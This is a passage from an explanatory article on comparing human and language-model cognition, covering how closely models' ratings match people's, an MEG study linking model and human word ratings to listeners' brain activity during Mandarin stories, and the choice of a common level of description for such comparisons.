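The match also depends on the model. Gemma 4 12B matched people best of the 46 models, but it was right only 61% of the time, compared with 71% for people. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were right 90% and 87% of the time and matched people less closely. If people and models share a mechanism, people seem to share it more with the weaker models than with the strongest.

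### Ratings and brain activity

Researchers can also take the opposite approach, recording people's brain activity and taking only ratings from models. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, used magnetoencephalography, which measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They recorded a speaker's brain activity while the speaker told eight stories in Mandarin, then recorded the brain activity of 22 listeners as they heard the stories. When a listener follows a story, some of their brain activity comes to resemble the speaker's.

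Separately, 20 people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 nouns and verbs from the stories on ten qualities, including emotion, space, time, and how social or alive the thing named is. The people used Likert-style scales. Hong and colleagues then tested how much each set of ratings helped predict the listeners' brain activity from the speaker's, beyond what the sounds of speech could explain.

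Overall, the models' ratings predicted the match between brains about as well as people's ratings did, but the ten qualities contributed in a different pattern. The largest differences were in emotion, how social a word is, and whether it names something alive. Larger models were closer to people but still differed from them.

Human and model ratings can explain the same total share of brain activity for different reasons. Suppose, hypothetically, that human ratings of emotion explain 4% of the activity and human ratings of space explain another 1%, while a model's emotion ratings explain 1% and its space ratings another 4%. Both sets explain 5%, so someone who compared only the totals would find no difference.

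The study shows which parts of the human ratings the models fail to reproduce, and that those parts are related to people's brain activity when they understand a story. It doesn't compare that brain activity with the models' own computation, because it had only ratings from the models.

### Choosing a common level of description

Studdiford and Lupyan altered the computation inside models but could only observe people's behavior, while Hong and colleagues recorded people's brain activity but used only the models' ratings. No existing method reveals the internal workings of people and models in the same way. Researchers can disturb a person's brain with magnetic pulses or give the person a second task at the same time, but they can't find and switch off the neurons that respond to the word "Chicago", as they can in a model. Brain cells also don't correspond one to one with the parts of a language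 model, so comparing even complete maps of the two would require common terms.

Whether reasoning models resemble people depends partly on the level at which they are compared. De Varda and colleagues defend their result at the "rational level", which concerns the problem a system solves and how the effort required rises with difficulty, not the steps it takes. Marin Dujmović, another critic of their study, notes that a bird and a car both take longer to travel farther, which does not show that they move in the same way. Hu and Wang accept this point and place their own findings at the rational level too. At that level, people and reasoning models do have something in common, but it does not amount to a shared strategy.

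The level of strategies is more useful for most questions about ratings, because researchers can test strategies in people and models without matching neurons to circuits. For example, to test whether a model's moral ratings depend on intent, as people's do, researchers can remove the intent from each scenario and check whether both sets of ratings change in the same way. They can then restore the intent to the text and suppress the model's internal signal for it. If the model's ratings change as they did when the intent was missing, the model was using intent and not some other feature of the wording that changed when the intent was removed.
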